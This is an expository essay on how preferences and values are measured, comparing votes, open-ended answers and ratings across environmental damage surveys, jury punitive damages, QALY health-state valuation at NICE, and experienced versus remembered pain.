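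The panel accepted that wording and context can bias votes in a survey, as they can in a real referendum. It argued that a survey need not do better than a referendum, because people accept that referendum results show something about what voters want. This is a good reason for a government to trust votes, but it doesn't show that a vote measures what a clean coast is worth to people more accurately than an open-ended answer does.

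The panel's other guidelines mostly aim to keep the estimates low. Damage already done is correctly measured by the least that people would accept as compensation, but the panel expected unrealistic answers to that question and recommended asking what they would pay to prevent a future spill. It said interviewers should remind people of undamaged places and of other uses for their money, let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did. The panel considered a survey unreliable if its answers barely changed with the size of the damage. It judged estimates from surveys that met these conditions "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

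### When an honest vote is the best vote

The panel acknowledged that respondents know the vote is hypothetical. That weakens its argument about strategy, because someone whose answer has no consequences has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, used standard economic theory to work out when an honest answer serves survey respondents best.

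Suppose a woman values preventing a spill at $40 and is told in a survey that it would cost her $30. Carson and Groves's basic condition is that the survey is consequential, meaning that she thinks the results may influence what the agency does and she cares what it does. Otherwise, her answer makes no difference to her, and the theory makes no prediction. Payment also has to be compulsory if the programme goes ahead. If it relied on donations, she could say yes to get the fundraising started and then leave the giving to others. Finally, she has to face a single yes-or-no question in which another yes can only make the programme more likely. With three programmes on offer, she might vote for her second favourite to keep out the worst.

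If she also believes the stated cost, voting yes is her best answer, because she gets something worth $40 for $30 if her vote changes the result and loses nothing otherwise.

When a survey asks an open-ended question about how much a respondent would pay for a programme, her best answer may not be the honest one. If she thinks the agency will go ahead when the average answer is high enough, and will charge everyone $30, she should write $1,000 if she values the programme at more than $30 and zero if she values it at less. If she thinks she will have to pay whatever she writes, she should write a small amount. Strategic answers could therefore explain why open-ended surveys produce many zeros and some large sums, which critics of contingent valuation had taken as a sign that people were answering as they would respond to a charity.

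This analysis also changes what the Montana experiment shows. The money there was a voluntary gift, so people had a reason to overstate what they would give in the survey and to understate it when asked for cash. The real donations may have been lower than what the rivers were worth to people, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure the error in the survey answers.

In a later commentary, Carson and Groves say the main purpose of their paper was to extend the revealed-preference approach. If a vote might affect policy, it is a choice with consequences, so even an economist who accepts only choices as evidence should be able to use it. But good incentives don't remove other influences on choice, such as the prominence effect, which could still lead voters to give the environment extra weight.

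### Votes and open-ended answers disagree

When researchers put both questions to similar groups, the votes usually imply higher values than the open-ended answers. The panel recommended the format that tends to give the larger number, even though it wanted conservative estimates and feared that open-ended questions would lead to exaggeration.

The gap has several possible causes. People may write low figures because they expect to pay what they write. The prominence effect may also play a part, as with the road safety programmes, since naming the most one would pay is a form of matching. Voters may treat the stated cost as a hint about what the programme is worth, in which case someone with no idea of its value could say yes at $10 and also at $100. They may also want to please the interviewer, which is why the panel suggested testing a version in which people put a written vote into a sealed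 box. The votes are too high if voters are trying to please or taking a hint from the cost, and the open-ended answers are too low if people write less than they would pay, but the size of the gap doesn't show which is true.

Survey researchers have since moved further towards choice. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) aimed to replace the panel's guidelines with a fuller set based on two more decades of research, and to separate the practices this research supports from those that remain uncertain. Their guidance covers health as well as the environment, and discrete choice experiments as well as contingent valuation. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly among programmes that differ in features and cost. This yields more information from each person but weakens the argument about incentives, since a respondent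 may reject a programme she would otherwise accept because an earlier question offered something similar for less.

### Jurors agree about outrage but not about dollars

Punitive damages are money that a jury orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation, to punish it and to deter others. American critics complained that the amounts were unpredictable. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) tested whether jurors disagreed about the wrongdoing or only about the money. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for lawyers. Exxon funded the experiment while appealing against $5 billion in punitive damages for the Alaskan oil spill, but the researchers state that the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

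The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and already won $200,000 in compensation. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish the company. A third group set punitive damages in dollars. Every case came in versions with a large or a medium-sized company, and four of the ten also came in versions with high or low harm, which made 28 versions in all.

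To estimate what juries would do, the researchers drew 12 people's answers to a case at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They did this for all 28 versions, repeated it with new random juries, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help at all.

| Scale | Agreement between 12-person juries | Agreement between 30-person juries | Agreement of a 12-person jury with the median dollar award of everyone asked |
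|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Dollar juries disagreed widely even about the case with the harshest punishment ratings, where the middle 95% of simulated awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Yet people of different sexes, ethnic groups, ages and incomes ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment the defendants deserved, and the correlations between the groups' average ratings were all above 0.96. Women's ratings were slightly harsher than men's.

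The last column shows, surprisingly, that a jury's punishment rating predicted the whole sample's dollar award better than a jury's own dollar award did.

### A scale without a reference case

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the erratic awards to the dollar scale. Their 0-to-6 rating scale had two ends, each described in words, while a dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no upper end. Psychologists use similar scales to study how people judge loudness, and they normally start by playing one sound and telling everyone to call it, say, 5. Without this reference value, called the modulus, each listener picks their own starting number, and the numbers vary enormously even when the listeners agree about how the sounds compare.

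The same thing can happen with jurors. Suppose two jurors both consider one case 2.5 times as bad as another. One awards $200,000 and $500,000, while the other awards $10 million and $25 million. They agree perfectly about the relative seriousness of the cases, but the defendant in either case would pay 50 times as much to one as to the other. If *s* is how serious a case seems and *m* is the juror's personal unit, the award is

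award = *m* × *s*.

People largely agree on *s* but disagree on *m*. Since every case gets a new jury, the size of an award depends heavily on which units the 12 jurors happen to use. Taking logarithms turns the product of *s* and *m* into a sum and shrinks the largest awards, which may be why Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found the logarithms of real awards fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues accept that finding but reply that companies have to pay the actual dollar amounts.

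If the explanation is right, a reference value should reduce the variation. Michael Saks and colleagues found that variation fell when they told people the average award for similar injuries, the usual range, or the awards in a few example cases. Health researchers limit answers differently in the time trade-off, where people can give up only as many years of life as the question offers.

### What the ratings leave out

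The agreement on ratings shows that jurors share a ranking, but a rating of 5 doesn't specify a dollar amount. The ratings of outrage and punishment also didn't vary significantly with the size of the company, which the jurors considered relevant. Their dollar awards were erratic, but they averaged $1,009,994 against large companies and $526,398 against medium ones, presumably because the same fine hurts a large company less.

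Sunstein and colleagues therefore suggest that jurors rate the case and that the court convert the rating into money. They fitted one curve relating punishment ratings to the median awards for medium companies and another for large ones, then used the curves to convert the ratings of simulated juries into awards. These awards were closer to the median of everyone's awards than those of dollar juries in 25 of the 28 versions. In the typical case, the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the curves to the same medians they used to judge the results.

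People also rated a case closer to the middle of the scale when they saw it alone than when they saw it with others. Real jurors see only one case, so their ratings would probably differ less from case to case than the ratings of people who saw ten.

Real jurors also talk to each other. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people gave their own judgments and then deliberated in groups of six. In the case of a man who nearly drowned on a badly built yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand. Juries also rated cases on a scale from 0 to 8, and they gave a higher rating than their median member when that member's rating was 4 or more, and a lower one when it was less. The medians in the earlier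 experiment therefore understated real awards, and discussion does not obviously make ratings more accurate.

A more basic objection to relying on jurors' outrage comes from the standard economic account, which holds that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape liability. If a company causes $200,000 of harm but has only a 50% chance of being held liable, it should pay $400,000 when it loses, half of it as punitive damages. Sunstein reports that people's awards didn't change when the researchers varied the chance of detection. A legislature that wanted to deter companies efficiently would therefore have little use for jurors' ratings, even if the jurors agreed closely.

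### Prices that express attitudes

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the dollar amounts given by survey respondents and jurors express attitudes, and that it is a mistake to read them as economic preferences. An attitude here is how strongly someone likes or dislikes a thing. On this view, when a survey asks for dollars, people state the strength of that feeling in dollars.

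This would explain why the number of birds made no difference. Someone who pictures a bird covered in oil feels much the same whether the survey mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000. The same explanation fits the finding that the average amounts people say they would pay for different public causes closely follow their average ratings of those causes, since both would express the same feeling. If this is right, surveys can show which causes people care about more, but multiplying the average amount by 100 million households doesn't measure what a coast is worth.

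The panel's requirement that answers respond to the size of the damage rules out some bad surveys, and a defender of surveys could cite it to argue that this criticism applies mainly to careless ones. But an answer can rise with the number of birds and still start from an arbitrary amount.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found this pattern with ordinary goods. They asked business students whether they would buy a product at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would pay at most. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports that students with numbers in the lowest fifth would pay $8.64 on average for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, and those in the highest fifth $27.91. Yet the students' relative prices were sensible, with better products priced higher. The researchers call this combination "coherent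 arbitrariness". They found that experience with a good did not reduce the effect and that markets don't necessarily reduce it either. Later experiments of this kind have generally found smaller effects, so a threefold difference shouldn't be taken as typical.

This result is a problem for votes as well as for stated prices. The question that shifted the students' prices was a yes-or-no question at a stated price, the form the panel recommended. If the cost on the ballot shifts what voters think the programme is worth, giving different costs to different groups changes the values that the researchers are trying to measure. Ariely and colleagues go further and conclude that demand curves estimated from real purchases need not reveal what consumers truly prefer.

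### Why one group chose votes and the other ratings

A court that has to value a spill needs an amount of money, and a vote can supply one because the cost is part of the question. A rating of how bad the spill was would not show what the polluter owes. With juries, the main problem was that they treated similar cases differently, and ratings reduce that. Asking 12 jurors to vote for or against a stated fine would reveal little, and whoever proposed the fine would have much of the influence. The case for ratings depends on the jurors' agreement with each other, not on incentives, and people who agree can still share a bias.

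Both groups also suggested using reference cases. Arrow and colleagues noted that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. They proposed that the government agree on damages for a few standard spills, after which surveys could ask whether preventing a new spill is worth more or less than preventing one of those. Sunstein and colleagues suggested that jurors could rank their case among a set of example cases. People would then only have to compare, which they do fairly consistently, but someone would still have to set the amounts for the reference cases. Arrow and colleagues would allow any method for this, including a jury of experts. Sunstein and colleagues consider using either experts or the median awards of a large sample of the public. A large sample would make the amounts predictable, because differences between people's personal units would average out.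 It would not remove the effect of an anchor that everyone had seen, such as a figure in the instructions, so a survey of 10,000 people could give a very precise median that would have been much higher or lower with a different figure.

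## Health states: why health agencies ask for choice-based values

A year without pain, like a clean coast, has no market price that a health service could use to value it. The service also has to compare treatments that do very different things, such as a cancer drug that adds a year of life and a cream that clears up eczema. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, for this. They give each state of health a value, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. Ten years at 0.7 come to 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative values.

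In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. NICE compares a treatment with the one patients already get, and divides its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. The government recently raised the limit NICE can apply to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY gained.

Patients describe their health in a short questionnaire, usually the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then look up the answers in a value set, a table with a value for every possible combination. The values come from surveys of the general public. Patients' ratings of their own lives are a separate kind of evidence.

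### One state, four methods

A person might walk without difficulty and not be anxious, but have moderate pain and some trouble with washing, dressing and everyday activities. A researcher could ask a member of the public to value this state in any of four ways.

The visual analogue scale is a rating. The respondent marks the state on a line from 0, the worst health she can imagine, to 100, the best. Suppose she puts this state at 55, being dead at 10, and full health at 100. The state is then 45 of the 90 points between being dead and full health, so its value is 0.50.

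In the standard gamble, a respondent chooses between living in a given health state for the rest of her life and a treatment that either restores full health or kills her at once. The interviewer varies the chance of success until she can't decide. If that happens at 85%, the state's value is 0.85.

In the time trade-off, she chooses between ten years in this state and a shorter time in full health, both followed by death. If she finds ten years in the state and seven healthy years equally good, the state's value is 0.70. A newer version, the composite time trade-off, also handles states worse than being dead. For those, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. If someone finds those twenty years only as good as five healthy years, the ten years in the state count as a loss of five healthy years, which gives a value of −0.5.

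In a discrete choice experiment, she only picks one option from each pair, such as this state for ten years or a state with no pain but worse mobility for eight. Her answers alone don't produce a number, so researchers collect many choices from many people and estimate the values that fit them best. If the pairs include neither death nor length of life, the estimates show how the states compare with each other but not how far they are from being dead. Suppose the estimate here is 0.65.

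The answers are invented, but standard gambles do tend to give the highest values and rating scales the lowest.

### From a value to a funding decision

Suppose that two treatments each cost £60,000 more per patient than existing care. One frees people in this state from all their symptoms for five years and doesn't affect how long they live. The other gives people three extra years of life in this state. If *v* is the value of the state, the gains in QALYs are

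symptom treatment: 5 × (1 − *v*)

life-extending treatment: 3 × *v*.

With a limit of £30,000 per QALY, a treatment has to gain at least two QALYs.

| Method | Value of the state | Symptom treatment, cost per QALY | Life-extending treatment, cost per QALY | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale | 0.50 | £24,000 | £40,000 | Symptom treatment |
| Discrete choice experiment | 0.65 | £34,300 | £30,800 | Neither |
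| Time trade-off | 0.70 | £40,000 | £28,600 | Life-extending treatment |
| Standard gamble | 0.85 | £80,000 | £23,500 | Life-extending treatment |

The better people think a state is, the more it is worth keeping someone alive in it, and the less there is to gain by curing it. A method that gives higher values therefore favours treatments that extend life over treatments that relieve symptoms.

### The rule and the case for it

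NICE requires the values to come from a representative sample of the UK population "using a choice-based method", according to the manual text reproduced in its 2026 consultation document, *Modular update*. In the manual's next paragraph, NICE acknowledges that different methods give different values, so results can't always be compared. NICE has the same requirement for its clinical guidelines. The rule excludes the visual analogue scale but allows the other three methods.

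The main argument for the rule is that a choice makes the respondent give something up. A health service that funds the life-extending treatment instead of the symptom treatment trades quality of life for length of life, and a time trade-off question asks for that exchange rate. If QALYs represent what the woman wants, her answer means that 10 × *v* = 7 × 1, so *v* is 0.7. She gives up nothing when she marks 55 on a line. If that mark is read as a value of 0.5, it implies that she would accept five healthy years in place of ten years in the state, but she refuses that exchange when the interviewer offers it.

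The standard gamble also has a footing in utility theory, since it is the von Neumann–Morgenstern method with full health and death as the best and worst outcomes. If the woman follows the theory's axioms, then the state must be worth

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

The time trade-off is less well justified because it requires the further assumption that a year in a given state counts the same whether it comes soon or late.

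The argument from incentives doesn't support NICE's rule, because no researcher can make a respondent live with her answer to a standard gamble. If only real choices count as evidence, neither her answer to the gamble nor her mark on a rating scale counts. The case for the rule has to rest on what a choice question makes people think about.

### What distorts gambles and time trade-offs

People tend to give high chances of success less weight than the axioms require, so a treatment has to offer better odds before they will accept it. On the curve Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices between money gambles in 1992, an 85% chance counts for about as much as a 65% chance should. If the woman weighs chances this way, her answer of 85% means the state is worth about 0.65 to her.

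Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains, has the same effect. The gamble asks her to risk a life she already has in the description. Suppose the state is worth 0.65 to her, and she counts losses double. She can gain 0.35 with chance *p* or lose 0.65 with chance 1 − *p*, so she is undecided when

*p* × 0.35 = 2 × (1 − *p*) × 0.65,

which makes *p* about 0.79. Even without any distortion of chances, the standard gamble would overstate the value of the state by 0.14.

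The time trade-off involves no chances, but its values depend on how people feel about the future. Suppose the state is worth 0.70 to the woman in any given year, and each year counts 5% less with her than the year before. Healthy years at the end of the decade then matter less to her, so she accepts about 6.4 healthy years instead of seven, and the value comes out as 0.64. Loss aversion raises the value, since she may be reluctant to give up any years at all. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, report suggestions that time trade-off values are too high overall, and attribute this to discounting and loss aversion together. Ordinary discounting lowers the values, so if they are too high, loss aversion is probably the larger influence.

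Researchers can try to measure and remove these distortions. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, valued three health states with both methods and got significantly different values. They then measured loss aversion, how people weight probabilities, and how the value of extra life years changes with their number. After they corrected for all three factors together, the two methods' values no longer differed significantly for any of the health states.

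This partly solves the problem seen in the road safety programmes, where each new way of asking had its own unknown bias. Researchers can use extra questions about risk and time to estimate the biases separately, without assuming that any one method is unbiased. But the correction is only as accurate as prospect theory, the account of risky choice it relies on. It also treats loss aversion as a mistake, although someone unwilling to risk death for better health may be stating a preference she would defend. And a difference can lose statistical significance because the corrections add noise to the values.

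### Visible and hidden sequences of choices

The standard gamble and the time trade-off are matching tasks, because both end with a number that makes two options equally good. They count as "choice-based" because interviewers get to that number by asking for a series of choices. Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing preference reversals*, tested whether reaching the number this way is enough to make the results agree with direct choices.

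They asked 250 students at the University of Murcia in Spain to imagine that they would die within days without treatment, and to choose between two treatments. The first offered an 80% chance of surviving with moderate pain, extreme anxiety, and some problems with walking, self-care and usual activities. The second offered a 20% chance of surviving in the milder state that the woman valued above. The students then chose between another, similar pair of treatments.

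The students also valued each treatment by a variant of the standard gamble. They chose repeatedly between the treatment and a reference treatment that offered a chance of full health, which the researchers varied over nine preset levels. The higher the chance a student required before choosing the reference treatment, the more the student valued the other treatment. The researchers used these values to rank the two treatments in each pair and compared that ranking with the student's direct choice.

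The researchers gave 150 of the students all the questions about each treatment together, so the sequence was easy to see. For the other 100, they mixed questions about the four treatments, so it was hard to notice that a question belonged to a series. Everyone did the whole exercise three times, and the table shows the last round.

| | Comparisons | Chose the riskier treatment but valued the safer one more | Chose the safer treatment but valued the riskier one more |
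|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sequence | 280 | 54 | 1 |
| Hidden sequence | 184 | 15 | 6 |

Reversals fell from about 20% of comparisons to 11%, and they no longer ran almost entirely in one direction.

Pricing bets in dollars favoured the long shot, whereas the valuation here favoured the safer treatment. Scale compatibility could explain both results, because the students were answering in chances and may have given the chance of survival extra weight. But the hidden sequences also used chances, so Pinto-Prades and colleagues prefer an explanation that Gregory Fischer and others proposed in 1999. It holds that the prominence effect depends on what people think the task's aim is, and is weaker when they can see that they are supposed to make two options equal. On this account, if the students couldn't see this aim, they treated each question as an ordinary choice.

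Hiding the sequence reduced reversals more on one pair than on the other. Based on each student's answers over all three rounds, 29% of students reversed on the pair described above when the sequence was visible, and 12% when it was hidden. On the other pair, the figures were 14% and 11%. The visible version that showed all nine questions in a single list produced the most reversals, and without it the second pair shows no difference.

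Hiding the sequence can also make some answers unusable. One hidden version asked all nine questions about every treatment in random order. In the first round, 19 of its 50 students answered too inconsistently to yield a value for at least one treatment in a pair. The other hidden version used each answer to pick the next question, which avoids contradictions and requires fewer questions.

Some of the reversals probably came from people who weren't sure what they wanted. On the pair described above, 37% of the students whose direct choices varied reversed, compared with 18% of those who picked the same treatment all three times. But all 34 reversals among the consistent students went in the same direction, which random error would not produce.

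All the methods in the experiment, visible and hidden, would satisfy NICE's rule because they all use choices, even though some often disagree with direct choices. Pinto-Prades and colleagues recommend hiding the aim as far as possible. That is good advice if direct choice is the standard, but a hidden sequence that agrees with direct choices probably also reproduces whatever distorts them. Showing people the aim might be an advantage if the researchers wanted them to weigh quality of life against survival carefully.

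### The defence of rating scales

In 2006 the health economists David Parkin and Nancy Devlin argued that economists had been too quick to dismiss visual analogue scales for use in funding decisions. They doubted that choice-based methods had the theoretical advantage claimed for them, or that the biases of rating scales were serious enough to rule those scales out.

The distortions above make the defence of ratings more persuasive. The standard gamble's basis in utility theory is of little use if people don't obey the theory. A rating involves neither chances nor sacrifices of time, so impatience or a fear of gambling can't affect it. QALYs are supposed to record how good a state of health is, and a respondent's attitude to risk has no obvious place in that. Ratings are also quick and cheap to collect, and respondents find them easier than deciding in which states they would rather be dead.

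People are known to avoid the ends of the scale, so they mark minor problems too low and very bad states too high. If they put a minor problem at 0.9, curing it for ten years counts as one QALY, as much as giving a dying person a healthy year. Yet most people with the problem might not give up even a month of life to be rid of it. Time trade-offs can err in the opposite direction, since anyone who refuses to give up any time to avoid a minor problem gives it a value of 1, and curing it then counts for nothing.

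Ratings also depend on the other states on the list. People spread their marks along the line, so the same moderate pain might get 40 among mild conditions and 65 among severe ones. Mellers and colleagues saw the same effect on the spacing of judgments about gambles. For health states, the spacing matters most, because QALYs are calculated from the distances between values. Researchers can make the values comparable by showing everyone the same list, but they still have to choose that list, and another one would give different values.

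Parkin and Devlin's position is strongest against the claim that ratings are uniquely flawed. If analysts can correct a standard gamble for loss aversion, they can also try to correct a rating for the effect of the list. The woman's refusal of the exchange is a harder objection for them. Funding decisions use her value as a rate of exchange between quality and length of life, and only some methods ask her about such an exchange. Her refusal shows that 0.5 misdescribes what she would accept, but it doesn't prove that 0.7 is correct, since she may simply be reluctant to give up years of life.

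### The new British values

The rule leaves much undecided even when researchers use the same broad method twice. Until now, NICE has relied on a value set from 1993 interviews with the British public, which used the time trade-off. It covers the older EQ-5D-3L, which has three levels for each problem and so 243 possible states. The newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels and 3,125 states. Researchers published an EQ-5D-5L value set for England in 2018, but after others raised concerns about its quality, NICE kept the old values and had researchers convert answers from the newer version to fit them.

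*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) presents a replacement based on 1,200 interviews across the UK, more than nine in ten of them by video. Respondents valued 102 states by the composite time trade-off, and the researchers estimated the rest with a statistical model. They excluded values that respondents said they would reconsider. This is a modest version of the idea that researchers should check how people arrived at an answer, but it depends on people noticing their own mistakes.

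NICE announced on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), published by the British drug industry's trade body. In its earlier consultation, NICE had argued that data from the early 1990s were unlikely to reflect what people now care about, and that methods for asking people and modelling their answers had improved.

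The change has large effects. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values. Almost every value went up, and those of severe states went up most.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +14% | −12% |
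| Other medicines that don't extend life | 11 | −37% | +59% |

The treatments in the second row included ones for migraine, eczema and psoriasis. The results were mixed for the remaining 11 decisions, which were on other medicines that extend life. This pattern matches the example with two treatments, where a higher value for the same state helped the treatment that extended life and hurt the one that relieved symptoms.

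Part of the reason is that the old statistical model took an extra 0.269 off the value of any state with an extreme problem in any of the five areas, which applied to 211 of the 243 states. A treatment that reduced extreme pain to moderate pain could therefore gain 0.269 in addition to the gain for the pain itself. The two value sets also rank the states differently, so some changes in health count as improvements under one and deteriorations under the other.

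Both sets are based on time trade-offs, so these differences don't come from choosing one response mode over another. Biz and colleagues attribute them to the people interviewed, how researchers carried out the valuation and which models they fitted. The questionnaire also changed. NICE cautions that the 59% comes from a small sample, and that most of the medicines concerned bring such small gains that a slight price cut could make up the difference. It doesn't expect many patients to lose access to treatment. The industry's own review of 71 appraisals found that some could, and Lamb writes that the industry's trade body wants NICE to monitor the effects closely.

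## Pain and life satisfaction: ratings of experience against choice

The people whose answers set NICE's values mostly imagine states of health they have never been in. Researchers can also ask people how they feel while something is happening to them. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues did this with harmless pain, then let the same people choose which painful experience to repeat.

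In a short trial, each participant held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which is still painful. Half the participants did the short trial first. Later, the experimenter told all the participants that they would repeat one of the trials exactly and asked them to choose which. Of the 32 participants, 22 chose the long trial, even though it included all the pain of the short one plus 30 more seconds of pain.

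Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use ratings that participants gave throughout both trials to explain the result. The meter went from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable). Of the 21 participants whose pain fell by at least two points during the last half-minute, on average from 8.5 to 4.4, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only 5 of the 11 whose pain eased little. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 people who didn't rate their pain as they went, 65% chose the long trial.

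People seem to judge a painful episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. Suppose that pain stays at 8.5 for one minute in a short trial, and that a long trial adds 30 seconds in which it falls evenly to 4.4. The rule gives the short trial a score of 8.5 and the long trial a score of (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45, so the long one seems milder. But the long trial contains more total pain. Added up second by second, its pain comes to about 704, compared with 60 × 8.5 = 510 for the short trial.

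The participants had no obvious reason to want more pain. They all took their hands out as soon as they could, none described the last half-minute as pleasant, and their relief was greater after the short trial. Most knew how long each trial had lasted. When people saw descriptions of two such episodes side by side, they almost always picked the short one, but when they judged the descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. The participants in the cold-water experiment chose between two memories they had formed separately. So the experiment is good evidence against trusting choices made from memory, but much weaker evidence against trusting choices between options people can see in full.

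Practice didn't correct the error in a similar experiment with noise. People heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. They tended to choose the longer version throughout ten decisions. People in repeated auctions saw how much money a bad bid cost them, but here the only feedback was another memory of the sounds, with the same bias.

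### Colonoscopy patients

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern among patients at a Toronto hospital who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients reported their discomfort every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but the correlation between length and later judgment was only 0.03. The correlation between later judgment and the average discomfort of the worst and last moments was 0.67.

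Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether adding a mild ending would make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. They randomly divided 682 patients into two groups. For one group, the doctor left the tip of the tube in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what had come before.

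| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy (median follow-up 5.3 years) | 48% | 53% |

The differences in memory are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in return rates could easily be. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings. Patients who remembered the colonoscopy as worse did return less often. Of those who ranked it as the worst experience on the list, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. None of the ratings made during the procedure significantly predicted who would return. A hospital that wants to predict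 which patients will return should therefore ask them how they remember the procedure, even though their memories are a poor record of how much they suffered.

The trial supports the neglect of duration better than the peak-end rule. Patients' later ratings correlated more closely with their average pain (0.56) than with their pain at its worst moment (0.44) or in the last few minutes (0.33). The ratings again correlated only weakly with the length of the procedure (0.10).

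In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) asks whether, given these findings, doctors should prolong a painful procedure if the patient will then judge it less bad. A doctor could defend the extra minute because it may encourage the patient to return for screening, which may help the patient live longer. Without some such benefit, the doctor would be causing pain only to improve the patient's opinion of the procedure.

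### Adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin trace experienced utility back to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. They argue that experienced utility can be measured separately from decision utility, which economists infer from choices. The basic unit of experienced utility is instant utility, how good or bad a moment feels, which people can report at the time. Remembered utility is a person's later verdict on an episode, and total utility is the sum of the instant utilities in the episode.

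Nobody feels a total, so the rule for adding needs a justification. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three conditions:

1. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that, given a technical assumption about continuity, the conditions hold exactly when the totals rank episodes in the same order as

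∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*.

Here *u*(*t*) is the rating at time *t*, and *v* is a function that converts ratings into amounts that can be added. It never decreases as the rating rises, and it gives 0 for a neutral moment. The order of the moments does not affect the result, so pain at the end counts the same as pain at the beginning. If raising the ratings of two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which is better, then *v* is a straight line and the ratings themselves can be added.

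Suppose one procedure causes pain of 8 for a minute, and another causes pain of 4 for two minutes. If *v* is a straight line, they are equally bad. If a minute at 8 is as bad as five minutes at 4, the shorter procedure is much worse. We can't tell from the ratings which is right, because someone has to judge how long a mild pain must last to be as bad as a short severe one. The time trade-off method requires the same kind of judgment, so rating moments doesn't remove the need for it.

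The conclusion that the cold-water participants chose more pain avoids this difficulty, because we need to know only that the last half-minute felt unpleasant throughout. Conditions 1 and 2 alone imply that adding a wholly unpleasant period can't improve an episode, whatever *v* is. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat this requirement as a logical principle.

Condition 3 would be implausible if it were about activities, but Kahneman and colleagues reply that it is about feelings. A long walk may be better than an afternoon of reading for someone who has sat at a computer all morning and worse for someone who has played tennis. The tennis player's rating of the walk already reflects her tired legs. Later pleasures also count when they occur, so the total for a safari can include the evenings of showing slides to friends. This works only if the ratings include everything that matters, and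 it isn't clear that they do. A marathon runner may value having finished apart from any pleasure she gets from remembering it, and no rating of her feelings at any moment would include that.

### When a choice is a mistake

Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the gap between choice and experience with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One of them shocks him whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between them. His choices would suggest that the toasters are equally good for him, even though he gasps in pain when he uses one of them.

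People with healthy memories can make a milder version of the same mistake. They can learn from experience only what they remember of it, so if they forget how long a pain lasted, their later choices will ignore its duration. They are also bad at predicting their feelings. In two experiments, people couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated eating or listening. Most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable, perhaps because they imagine becoming paraplegic rather than living with it for years.

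Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare as choice, the people who repeated the long trial were better off for doing so. Kahneman and colleagues instead treat the claim that people maximise utility as one that evidence can refute. They don't conclude that officials should overrule people's choices. They think the value of freedom and the danger of abuse of power are better reasons for leaving people alone than the belief that everyone knows what is good for them.

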